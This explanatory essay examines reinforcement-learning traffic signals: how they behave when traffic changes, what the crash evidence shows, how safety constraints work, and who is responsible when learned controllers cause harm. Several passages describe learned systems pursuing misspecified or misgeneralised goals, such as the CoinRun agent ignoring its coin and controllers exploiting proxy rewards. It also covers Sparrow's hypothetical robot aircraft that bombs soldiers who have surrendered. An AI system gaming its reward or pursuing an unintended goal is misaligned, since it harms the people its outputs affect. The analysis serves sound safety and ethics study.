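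*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* provides the best evidence on how much a change in traffic matters. At a simulated four-way junction, the learned signal cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. A policy trained on a single pattern of trips coped with similar patterns but did worse on very different ones. A policy trained on varied patterns beat actuated control even on patterns very different from those in its training. We can't tell from these delay results whether the weaker policy was pursuing the wrong goal or just timing its greens badly. But they suggest that designers can prevent much of the problem, at least for changes in demand that they think to simulate.

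Robotics researchers still face comparable failures. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They describe these policies as brittle when the visual scene changes. Their remedy reached an average success rate of 69.1 per cent on a robustness test, against 57.7 per cent for the best alternative.

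### A policy that keeps learning

Designers can also let a traffic signal keep learning at the junction, as *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes. The signal first learns from data that the designers collect while running fixed timetables. After installation, the program updates the network each time it has collected a set number of new samples. With a decision every five seconds and an update every 720 samples, the policy would change every hour.

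With this design, *exploration*, the occasional trial of an action that doesn't look best, also happens on a live street. The proposed signal uses a common method called ε-greedy, which picks a random action in a fixed share of decisions and the best-looking one otherwise. A signal that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. If 1 per cent are random, that is about 173 a day. If the only choices are to hold or switch, about 86 of those go against the policy's estimate. Some of them will cut a green light short for no reason a driver could see.

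Starting a controller with no prior knowledge is worse. Texas A&M University reports that a self-learning traffic signal took about two days to learn which actions eased congestion in a simulation of a real junction. The researchers planned to start future versions from an existing controller's behaviour, with a guaranteed minimum level of performance.

Designers can limit the damage with an *action mask*, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses. A mask can enforce minimum green times even when the controller chooses at random. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA (2024), a German research institute, also uses one for aspects of driver psychology that are hard to express in a reward. Designers can also avoid live exploration by training the controller on historical records, as *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (2023) does with data from a real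 junction. However, such records provide less evidence about timings the old signal never used.

Updates bring a different risk. The same numbers in the network determine the signal's timing for a July afternoon and a January night, so an update that improves one can make the other worse. Engineers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and if a summer update harmed the winter timing, people might not notice until January. Yet further training doesn't reliably remove unwanted behaviour. Brown and Young found that agents kept favouring features of their first goal after a second round of training that didn't reward those features. A signal retrained on bridge-closure traffic could therefore keep some of its preference for the main road.

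A learning traffic signal also gathers its data from traffic it has helped to shape. If it gives a side street too little green time, some drivers will take another route. The detectors then record less demand on the side street, and the next update may shorten its green time further. The data would appear to confirm that the side street needs little green time, but they would omit the drivers who now avoid it.

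### How many signals keep learning after release

How much this matters in practice depends on how many controllers keep learning after installation, and nobody appears to have published a count. That number is also relevant to the philosopher Andreas Matthias's claim that errors are unavoidable in machines that learn in operation.

The limited evidence suggests that the number is very small, mainly because there are so few learned signals on real streets. Many cities run adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT, but these adjust their timing with traffic-flow models rather than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues knew of no deployments in 2022, but there was at least a field test around that time. In Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, project leader Arthur Müller says his team was the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning on traffic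 lights under real conditions, in the German town of Lemgo. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the Lemgo signal, describes industrial uses of the method as rare.

The Lemgo team trained its network in a simulation of the junction before the field test. The German science news service idw quotes Müller as saying that the agent "will need to be adjusted accordingly". This suggests that engineers revise the policy between versions, rather than the policy updating itself at the roadside, but the quotation is ambiguous.

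In an intermediate design, the policy changes after release, but a person is involved in the changes. *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) starts with several policies trained on stored data, then uses human feedback to choose among them and fine-tune them online. It tests this method on a traffic-light task with data from Hangzhou, China.

Henri Meeß, of a Fraunhofer institute for transport, lists the need for guarantees among the reasons why learned control had not moved from simulation into practice. A policy that changes every hour is harder to guarantee than a frozen one, so the first signals to be approved will probably be frozen. Continued learning is therefore mostly a risk of proposed designs for now, but changed surroundings are a risk for every signal, including frozen ones.

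### What an investigator would find

Investigators in the imagined city would have three main kinds of evidence: the reward recalculated from real traffic, the results of tests on the policy, and the history of every change to the network since release. The table includes the misspecified reward because they would have to confirm or rule out that explanation first.

| Cause | Reward on real traffic | Tests | Version history | Decision to examine |
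|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | High, although crashes have increased | Good scores on the reward, bad results on a separate safety measure | No changes needed to explain the fault | What the designers put in the reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low in unfamiliar conditions | Skilful pursuit of the wrong thing when a training coincidence no longer holds | No changes needed | Which conditions the designers used for training and testing |
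| Changed surroundings | Good at first, then lower, often from a date someone can identify | Passes the original tests but does badly on recent traffic | Same policy, but changes to the road, detectors or nearby signals | How the operator watched for changes and why it kept the signal running |
| Continued learning | Shifts after updates, or dips after random actions | Released and current versions choose differently in the same state | Updates since release | Who allowed live learning, and who approved the updates |

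The reward column is based on a rough test, which scores the policy's real-world behaviour with the original reward. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralisation.

The reward may be the hardest evidence to get. *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* points out that many research systems rely on rewards that real-world sensors can't directly supply. A city might therefore have no reward log and have to estimate the reward from coarser counts. If it has a log, someone should compare it with a camera or a manual count, in case a detector was stuck.

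Goal misgeneralisation and changed surroundings can look alike, because a wrong goal often shows only when traffic changes. The investigators could load the released policy into a simulator, reproduce the bridge closure and watch how it fails. Long, well-timed greens for an empty main road would suggest that the policy had learned a wrong goal that coincided with the intended one in training. Erratic timing would suggest that it can't handle the new traffic. In either case, bridge closures are ordinary enough that the investigators should ask the designers why training didn't include one. If the cause were a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when the signal went on sale, the operator's monitoring would matter more.

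An accident may have more than one cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly. Continued learning can also combine with a misspecified reward. Investigators would then find that the score rose with each update and that the crash rate rose too. Going back to the released version might undo some of the harm, but the next round of training would bring that harm back unless someone also corrected the reward.

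## Do learned traffic signals cause more crashes?

The crashes in the imagined city depend on the assumption that short, irregular green lights cause collisions. Nobody appears to have documented a learned signal raising the crash rate on a public street, but this is only weak reassurance because so few learned signals have run on one. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, adaptive signals that don't use reinforcement learning, and learned speed limits on an American motorway.

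### What the controller decides

In the survey of research that Chen and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of learned signal designs choose which phase comes next and how long it lasts. Another 32 per cent keep a repeating cycle and adjust its length, or the order of its phases and their share of the time. Either way, the controller influences how often the lights change.

Engineers normally prevent the network from changing other settings. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), a simulation study of signals that favour buses, uses a typical arrangement. The learned controller requests a green phase every four seconds, and a separate program switches the signal only if the timing rules allow it. This program keeps each green between 20 and 50 seconds and automatically inserts a three-second yellow. *Reinforcement Learning-Based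 Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* also fixes the phase order, so its controller learns only how long each green should last, between 15 and 60 seconds.

Real signal programs can be stricter than simulators. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) derived several sets of rules from real signal plans in Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona. Three of these sets ruled out about 43 per cent of the phase changes.

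Signal cabinets normally also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens come on together. The learned policy has no control over it.

These limits vary from place to place. According to Chen and colleagues, the US federal manual leaves yellow times and all-red times (when every direction has a red light so the junction can clear) to engineering judgement. One research controller in their review set its own yellow times.

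### How permitted timings can cause crashes

When a green light ends, some drivers are too close to the stop line to brake comfortably but too far away to be sure of getting through. Engineers call this stretch of road the *dilemma zone*. A common rule of thumb puts it between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds from the stop line, or about 35 to 76 metres at 50 km/h. If the driver in front brakes while the one behind expects to keep going, they may collide.

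More frequent switching catches more drivers in the dilemma zone. Suppose a junction has two phases, with three-second yellows and greens that are allowed to last from 20 to 50 seconds. The main road gets about 34 yellows an hour if every green lasts 50 seconds, and 78 if every green lasts 20 seconds. With 600 free-flowing cars an hour, the dilemma zone contains half a car on average, so the number of drivers caught there rises from about 17 to 39 an hour.

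The controller may have no data on these drivers. Al Rafi and colleagues report that loop detectors in the road cover at most about 35 metres, except in designs for the dilemma zone on fast roads, which reach nearly 100 metres. A network that relies on short-range loops would get a count of the queue at the stop line but no data on a car 60 metres away.

In countries that drive on the right, left turns are a separate risk. On a *permitted* left turn, drivers have a green light but must wait for a gap in oncoming traffic, while on a *protected* one, the oncoming traffic has a red light. Permitted turns reduce delay but are more dangerous, so a reward based only on waiting time favours them.

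### A test with drivers who don't give way

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) used SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each car individually, to count collisions under learned signals. To produce collisions, they raised the probability that drivers ignore conflicting vehicles already in the junction. They tested an invented four-way junction and a copy of one in Cologne with real traffic flows. Their starting controller, trained with 3DQN, had a reward based only on waiting time.

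They then added safety rules for left turns from the US federal signal timing manual. One rule treats a permitted left turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic exceeds 45 mph. They built these rules into the controller in several ways, including:

- SafeLight-Act, a filter that replaces an unsafe action, for example by giving left-turning drivers a red light
- SafeLight-R, which changes the reward to penalise preferences that differ from the safe action
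- SafeLight-Loss, which adds a similar penalty to the formula that training minimises

They compared these versions with a fixed-time plan and two earlier methods that balance safety against mobility. Syn-R combines both goals in one reward, while Syn-Q combines separate value estimates for them. The table shows averages over ten runs on the invented junction, from a second set of tests that used another learning method, IPPO. The delays are presumably in seconds.

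| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Fixed-time plan | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Syn-Q | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| Syn-R | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R | 16.60 | 0.0 |

Compared with the fixed-time plan, the learned controller without safety rules reduced delay by 61 per cent but had 3.5 times as many collisions. SafeLight-R had no collisions and still reduced delay by 39 per cent. Its lower collision count than SafeLight-Act's is weak evidence that it is safer, because zero collisions in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per run.

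The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the safety rules, because Du and colleagues label the controller without them as 3DQN but built the SafeLight versions in this table on IPPO. However, they found a similar pattern when they used 3DQN throughout. SafeLight-R then had 99.32 per cent fewer collisions than the original controller on the invented junction, and SafeLight-Act had 93.94 per cent fewer there and 86 per cent fewer in Cologne.

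This is good evidence that rewarding a controller only for short waits can produce a more dangerous signal, at least where the controller can use permitted left turns. It is weaker evidence for the imagined city's story, because the collisions in Du and colleagues' study come from drivers who fail to give way, whereas the city's come largely from drivers surprised by a yellow. Their only conventional baseline was a fixed-time plan, so the results don't show how a learned signal compares with actuated control. Because they deliberately made drivers reckless, the 24.5 collisions per run are useful for comparing controllers but not for predicting crash rates.

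Du and colleagues also found that collisions generally increased when the controller could choose phases in any order. They give this as one reason most real signals follow a cycle. Drivers may come to rely on the usual order, so the effect could be larger on real roads.

### What simulated conflicts can show

Most simulators are built to keep cars from hitting each other, so researchers often count near misses, or *conflicts*, instead of crashes. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction, defines two common measures. *Time-to-collision* is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their current paths and speeds. For a car following another, it is

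$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap between the cars}}{\text{speed of the car behind}-\text{speed of the car in front}}$$

If the gap is 15 metres and the car behind is 10 metres per second faster, the time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds. *Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. According to *PRISA* (2026), which describes a safety-monitoring system with laser sensors, time-to-collision is the best measure for rear-end conflicts and post-encroachment time is the best for crossing paths.

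In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on their usual rewards, then scored them on a hidden objective. The safety version of this objective gave conflicts with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds a weight of 2 and queues a weight of 0.5. On every road network, the ordinary controllers did worse than a reference controller trained directly on the objective, as they also did on hidden objectives about efficiency, emissions and fairness. That suggests a controller trained for traffic flow misses some possible safety improvements. It doesn't show that such a controller causes more conflicts than a conventional signal, because the score mixes conflicts with queues and the reference controller was trained on that score.

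Conflicts are much more common than crashes, so comparing two signals by their conflicts takes less data. According to *HERMES*, the premise of this method is that conflicts and crashes have related causes. If a learned signal produced twice as many conflicts as the old one in the same simulated traffic, a city would have good reason not to install it yet.

The number of conflicts counted depends on which measure researchers use and how they model drivers. Al Rafi and colleagues use only time-to-collision, which suits rear-end conflicts better than crossing conflicts, such as the left-turn collisions in *SafeLight*. Their standard simulated car can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, and their snow version at 1.5. From a top speed of about 48 km/h, the standard car needs about 20 metres to stop and the snow version about 60. If the light turned yellow when a car was 40 metres away, the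 standard car could therefore stop in time but the snow version could not.

Predicting the number of crashes from conflicts is harder still. Researchers would need to know how many conflicts occur per crash on real roads, and that ratio may change under a new signal. If drivers are used to regular greens, a conflict after a sudden yellow could be more dangerous than a similar one under the old plan. A conflict count used as a reward would be another proxy that a controller could exploit.

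### Crash records from ordinary adaptive signals

Adaptive signals that don't use reinforcement learning have a safety record from actual use. Most use an optimisation method that engineers designed by hand. They are relevant because, like learned signals, they vary their timing in ways a driver can't fully predict.

Simple before-and-after comparisons of crashes can mislead because cities often install new signals where crashes have recently been high, and unusually high counts tend to fall even without a new signal. Many studies therefore use the *empirical Bayes* method, which combines a junction's own record with that of similar junctions to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the new signal. Dividing the actual number of crashes by this estimate gives a *crash modification factor*. A factor below 1 means fewer crashes than expected.

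*Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (2018) used this method on two American systems, SURTRAC and InSync. The factor was 0.87 for all crashes and 0.64 for those that killed or injured someone. Rear-end crashes, which are part of the problem in the imagined city, made up a smaller share than before, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The sample was modest. For one of the study's estimates, the CMF Clearinghouse (2018), a US federal database of road-safety estimates, lists 41 sites in Pittsburgh, with 405 crashes before installation and 271 afterwards over a similar length of time.

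A study for the U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that adaptive signals reduced total crashes in Virginia by 13.3 per cent. In the worst case it observed, they had no measurable effect on safety. It estimated their benefits at about 66 times their costs if the Virginia reduction applied, and 25 times if safety didn't improve.

Tang (2020), in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, calls the results of earlier studies mixed and criticises many of the studies for small samples and weak designs.

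Given these studies, variable timing is probably not dangerous in general. Adaptive systems may even prevent crashes by making main-road traffic stop less often, and a learned signal might do the same. But the studies cover timing methods that engineers designed and could inspect, so they provide little evidence about what a network might do if its reward leaves out safety.

### Learned control on real roads

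Fraunhofer's field test in Lemgo remains the clearest example of a learned signal on a real street, but no crash comparison from it seems to be available. *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) says that real-world use has been limited to some Asian cities. It gives the example of Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou, which it credits with cutting congestion by about 15 per cent. But it describes City Brain as a different kind of neural network, so this may not be a case of reinforcement learning.

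Data from one junction couldn't show whether learned signals cause more crashes. If junctions averaged 2.0 crashes a year under the old signal and 2.6 under the new one, a city would need data from about 50 of them, for a year before and a year after the change, to distinguish the increase clearly from chance.

There is more data on learned speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Since March 2024, they have set limits between 30 and 70 mph to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The reward used to train them includes a safety term.

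Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before variable limits began in June 2023 with crashes in the year after. They separately counted crashes that happened when the signs showed a reduced limit or, for the earlier year, when they would have shown one.

| Signs | Crashes per month before | Crashes per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Normal maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
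| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper's summary claims a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, which appears to come from adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier incident, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

The learned controllers set the limits for only the last three and a half months of the second year. A rule-based system set them before that, and the analysis pools data from both systems. The figures, which Zhang and colleagues call preliminary, give no sign that learned control made the road more dangerous, but they can't show that it made the road safer than the older system did.

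### Penalties and hard constraints

Designers can discourage dangerous behaviour with a penalty in the reward, or prevent it with a hard constraint on the controller's actions.

Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026), in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the weakness of a penalty. They trained a controller for a ramp meter, a traffic light that limits how quickly cars join a motorway. If it holds back too many cars, the queue can spill back onto city streets. Their reward is

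$$r_t = 1.5\hat v_m+\hat v_u+0.5\hat v_d-2\hat o_m-\hat o_u-\hat l_q-20\,C_{\text{spillback}}$$

The $\hat v$ terms are traffic speeds at, upstream of and downstream of the merge, as shares of free-flow speed. The $\hat o$ terms measure how densely cars occupy the road, and $\hat l_q$ is how full the ramp is. The spillback term $C_{\text{spillback}}$ is 0 until the ramp is 90 per cent full, then rises to 1 when the ramp is full. At 91.5 per cent full, the spillback penalty is already enough to cancel the full reward from all three speed terms at free-flow speed.

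Even so, spillback averaged 69 seconds per simulated hour. The average was 456 seconds with an established rule-based controller and only 1.5 seconds with no metering. So most of the spillback came from metering, which also cut total travel time by about a third. Mehamlia and colleagues say that this "soft penalty" does not guarantee that the controller will avoid spillback. Training maximises a total, so a policy that causes some spillback can still score best if it improves motorway traffic enough. A crash penalty for a traffic signal would have the same limitation, as did the crash weight in the earlier choice between policies A and B.

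The Nashville designers used both approaches. National rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph between one sign and the next as drivers approach a queue. The safety term in the reward encouraged the controllers to follow this rule, but violations were still possible, so Zhang and colleagues also enforced it with an action mask. Further checks correct the remaining choices before they reach the signs.

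One of those checks caught a mismatch between training and the real road. The designers had trained all the controllers with the same maximum limit, but six signs in each direction had a lower one. The checks therefore corrected about 19 per cent of westbound decisions, or about 2 per cent excluding those signs.

Hard constraints can be added with little loss of performance. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi and colleagues tested several differences between training and use, and restricting phase changes was among the least harmful. Performance improved further when a filter replaced each forbidden request with the controller's best permitted choice. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) describes a similar filter that checks each proposed action against a formal model of the safety rules.

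A hard constraint guarantees only what its rule covers. SafeLight-Act was designed to prevent every collision, but Du and colleagues found two kinds that it missed, both involving a yellow light. In one, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In the other, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when the light turned red, and a car with a conflicting path hit it. The filter couldn't prevent either kind because the left-turn rules didn't cover yellow or all-red periods.

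Penalties can also work well on average. In *SafeLight*'s results table, the version that changed the reward did at least as well as the filter. A designer can sensibly use a penalty for outcomes that depend on how drivers behave, such as hard braking, and a constraint for anything the signal controls completely.

In the imagined city, a minimum green of 20 seconds would have ruled out very short greens, but not irregular ones. The city could also have limited how much a green may change from one cycle to the next, or required the controller to commit to each change in advance and show drivers a countdown. But a countdown would delay each change, and Al Rafi and colleagues found that delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a request and the change of lights reduced the performance of unmodified controllers more than any other kind of difference they tested. Controllers that predicted what traffic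 would look like after the delay recovered most of the lost performance.

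## The argument that nobody is responsible

Suppose investigators find that the learned timing caused the imagined city's crashes. The designers could reply that they never chose short, irregular greens and could not have predicted them. The traffic department could reply that it ran the system exactly as the manual instructed. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that excuses like these can be perfectly good, and that people will have them more often as machines learn more for themselves.

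### The elevator, the Mars vehicle and the robot pet

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, which explains what to expect from the machine. Simple things don't need a manual because people already know what to expect from them. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

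Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for some accidents. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He thinks society bears the cost of this loss.

He then imagines a vehicle that learns. It stores images of the ground it has driven over, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers around ground that looks difficult. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and the code correct, since the choice of route depended on what the vehicle recorded after landing.

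Matthias's elevator is the closest of his examples to a traffic signal. It uses reinforcement learning to reduce waiting and travel times in an office tower, and keeps adjusting as people's movements change. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waits will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child while galloping.

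His remaining example is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its programmer deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Matthias excuses him for the false alarms because he chose the less dangerous error and everyone knows the program's limits. Unlike the elevator's maker, who could not have known what the elevator would do, the programmer knew about the errors and made the best choice available. This difference matters when people ask whether someone should have released the machine at all.

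The examples illustrate an account of how programming has changed. A "coder" writes every statement and can find and fix every mistake. The designer of a neural network can't read what it has learned and has to test the network instead. If the network keeps learning in use, even the tests go out of date, and the designer has to permit errors because the machine learns by making them. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program itself. The programmer is now a "creator of software organisms", and much of the control has passed to the surroundings in which the machine learns.

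Matthias's argument applies only partly to a signal with a frozen network, because its makers can test the exact policy they sell. It applies best to signals that keep learning after they are sold, which will probably be rare for now.

Matthias's one concession, in a footnote, is that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe system to sell instead.

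### The argument in four premises

Matthias doesn't number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack that knowledge and control.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Society will not give such machines up.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible when a learning machine causes harm, and the fourth implies that such harm will continue. Matthias argues for every premise except the third, which he mostly takes for granted.

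Even if all four are true, they don't quite establish a responsibility gap. Nobody was responsible for the loss of the remote-controlled Mars vehicle either, and Matthias doesn't object to that. *Instrumental Robots* describes the puzzle as one where nobody seems to be responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be. That somebody ought to be responsible is a separate claim, and some of the most interesting objections are to it.

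### Sparrow's robot aircraft

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case they aren't to blame. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The military prefers to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery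 accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar. But he thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. He also argues that the machine can't be responsible, because nobody could punish it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves. Matthias expects society to keep its learning machines and wants it to change its moral and legal practice, but Sparrow thinks using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death.

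Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Sparrow's argument also depends on a machine having something like reasons of its own, and he leaves open how far any machine will have them. A traffic signal that only chooses whether to keep a light green or change it has no such reasons. By Sparrow's account, it belongs with artillery, where whoever decides to use the device is responsible when it misses.

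### How much knowledge and control responsibility requires

The premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control is plausible for blame but much less so for other kinds of responsibility, which is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci split the responsibility gap into four. The examples below apply their definitions to the imagined city.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Designers, manufacturer and city all have good excuses |
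| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | An engineer can't tell an injured driver why the green ended early |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to the public | The council asks what the reward measures, and the manufacturer calls it a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The designers think of crashes as the traffic department's problem |

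Matthias's argument is about culpability, so it doesn't excuse the city from publishing its signal logs. A gap in active responsibility can precede an apparent culpability gap and help create it. If the designers never thought about crashes because they considered safety somebody else's job, they can truthfully say afterwards that they didn't foresee any, but their failure to think about crashes may itself be a fault.

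Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Companies and government departments could already cause harm that no individual member could have predicted or prevented, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Learning systems make the problem worse by adding opacity. This fairly corrects the claim that the problem is new, but it doesn't completely answer Matthias, because a lone inventor who built the galloping robot pet would still have an excuse.

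*Find the Gap* raises a more general objection. People often act without full knowledge or control, and they still hold one another responsible. A driver who changes lanes without checking her mirror doesn't know a cyclist is beside her, but most people would blame her for the collision. Matthias's best reply is that she could have looked, whereas the elevator's maker had no way to discover the half-hour wait in advance. So the objection shows that responsibility doesn't require actual knowledge, but it leaves open how much the makers of a learning machine could have found out.

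*Find the Gap* also draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify holding people responsible partly on the grounds that it helps make them more responsible. Blaming designers might well make future designers more careful. But Matthias objects that this blame would be unjust, and its good effects would not make it just.

### Blame for deciding to use the machine

People can usually control whether a machine is used, even if they can't control what it does next. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager or the head of a road-safety agency can be culpable for putting or allowing a vehicle on public roads if they knew that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure that this applies to the developers, who have less say in such decisions.

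Matthias's premise about ignorance can be used against him. If the makers know that they can't predict the machine, they know something important about it, and they control its release. His footnote about warnings relies on the same idea, so he concedes more there than he suggests.

Matthias could reply, as he does for the cancer program, that releasing the machine was justified because its benefits outweighed its risks and nothing safer would have done the job. But if the release was justified, nobody did anything wrong, and the harm is like the accident on Mars. If it wasn't justified, whoever approved it is open to blame. It is hard to find a case where the release was wrong but nobody is to blame for it. The best candidate is a release that no single person could have recognised as reckless because the relevant facts were spread among many people, and that can also happen with machines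 that don't learn.

Sparrow also replies that an officer who is held responsible for deploying a weapon is blamed for acts she didn't control. He has a point about how much blame is fair. If an official carelessly approves a signal, luck partly determines whether one crash follows or ten. The same problem arises with two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian while the other gets home safely. Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame, but hardly anyone thinks that luck excuses both drivers.

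Matthias also rejects an appeal to statistics. He says that even if 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, there is no guarantee against errors. This is true, but people can judge a risky decision without a guarantee. A city that knew how often a signal was likely to produce dangerous timing would have most of what it needed to decide whether to install it.

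### Hilbert's unbroken chain of intent

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues that human intentions run all the way through a learning system. He divides them into five layers:

- Layer 0 is the objective. Someone decides what the system will optimise.
- Layer 1 is training, including the choice of data and network design.
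- Layer 2 is deployment. Someone decides where the system will run and with what safeguards.
- Layer 3 is use, which covers the instructions people give it.
- Layer 4 is the duty to watch for harm afterwards and respond to it.

In the imagined city, Layers 0 and 1 belong to the designers, Layer 2 to the manufacturer and the city, and Layer 4 mainly to the city. Layer 3 is almost empty because drivers give the signal no instructions.

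Hilbert calls the chain from objective to output "unbroken by design". He says it would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that nobody could trace to any human input, and no existing system can do that. If a second model generates the reward, the chain gets longer, but somebody still gave that model its task.

Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific a person's intent was and what they knew or should have known, using the legal scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. He doesn't claim that anyone intended the harm. A manufacturer who makes a die that always lands on the same face intends that result, while one who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer might need to warn the buyer. The chance of this is about 0.08 per cent (Hilbert gives 0.01 per cent, which is the chance for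 one particular number, such as five sixes). The manufacturer can therefore expect about eight such runs in 10,000 sets of five rolls, even though they can't predict any single roll.

A healthcare example fits his argument. The designers of a program for selecting patients for extra care built it to predict healthcare costs, as a stand-in for medical need. As a result, the Black patients it selected were sicker than the White patients it selected. The designers didn't intend this, but they chose the stand-in, and an investigator can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

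Hilbert's inference needs more care when training produces a strategy that nobody thought of. For the traffic signal, the inference would be that because the designers intended shorter waits, and short, irregular greens turned out in training to shorten them, the designers are responsible for those greens.

To support this kind of step, Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your chosen end. But Anscombe's principle is about means that a person takes, whereas the signal's designers set up a search that found a means they didn't know about. Suppose a passenger offers a taxi driver double the fare to reach the airport in ten minutes, and the driver runs a red light. The passenger intended to arrive quickly, but that isn't enough to make her share the blame for the red light. Whether she does depends on whether she should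 have expected the offer to have that effect.

Goal misgeneralisation is an even harder case for the principle. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the wall, which was not a means to its designers' end. Nothing was wrong with the objective they chose, and any fault was in the training levels.

Hilbert's second argument is better. He says that liability requires only that people's deliberate decisions made this category of harm a foreseeable risk. That seems right, but it makes liability depend mostly on foreseeability. An investigator can use the chain of intent to identify who made which choices, and foreseeability helps to determine whether a choice was a fault. Matthias could accept the entire chain, since people chose his elevator's objective of reducing waiting. He questions what those people could have known.

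The die comparison has a similar limit, because the maker of a fair die knows the odds, while the makers of a learned policy may not know how often it will produce irregular greens until they test it. Hilbert also allows the chain to become more and more "attenuated". If it became so weak that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind, nobody would be even negligent on his own scale, although the chain would still be unbroken and the law could still hold someone liable.

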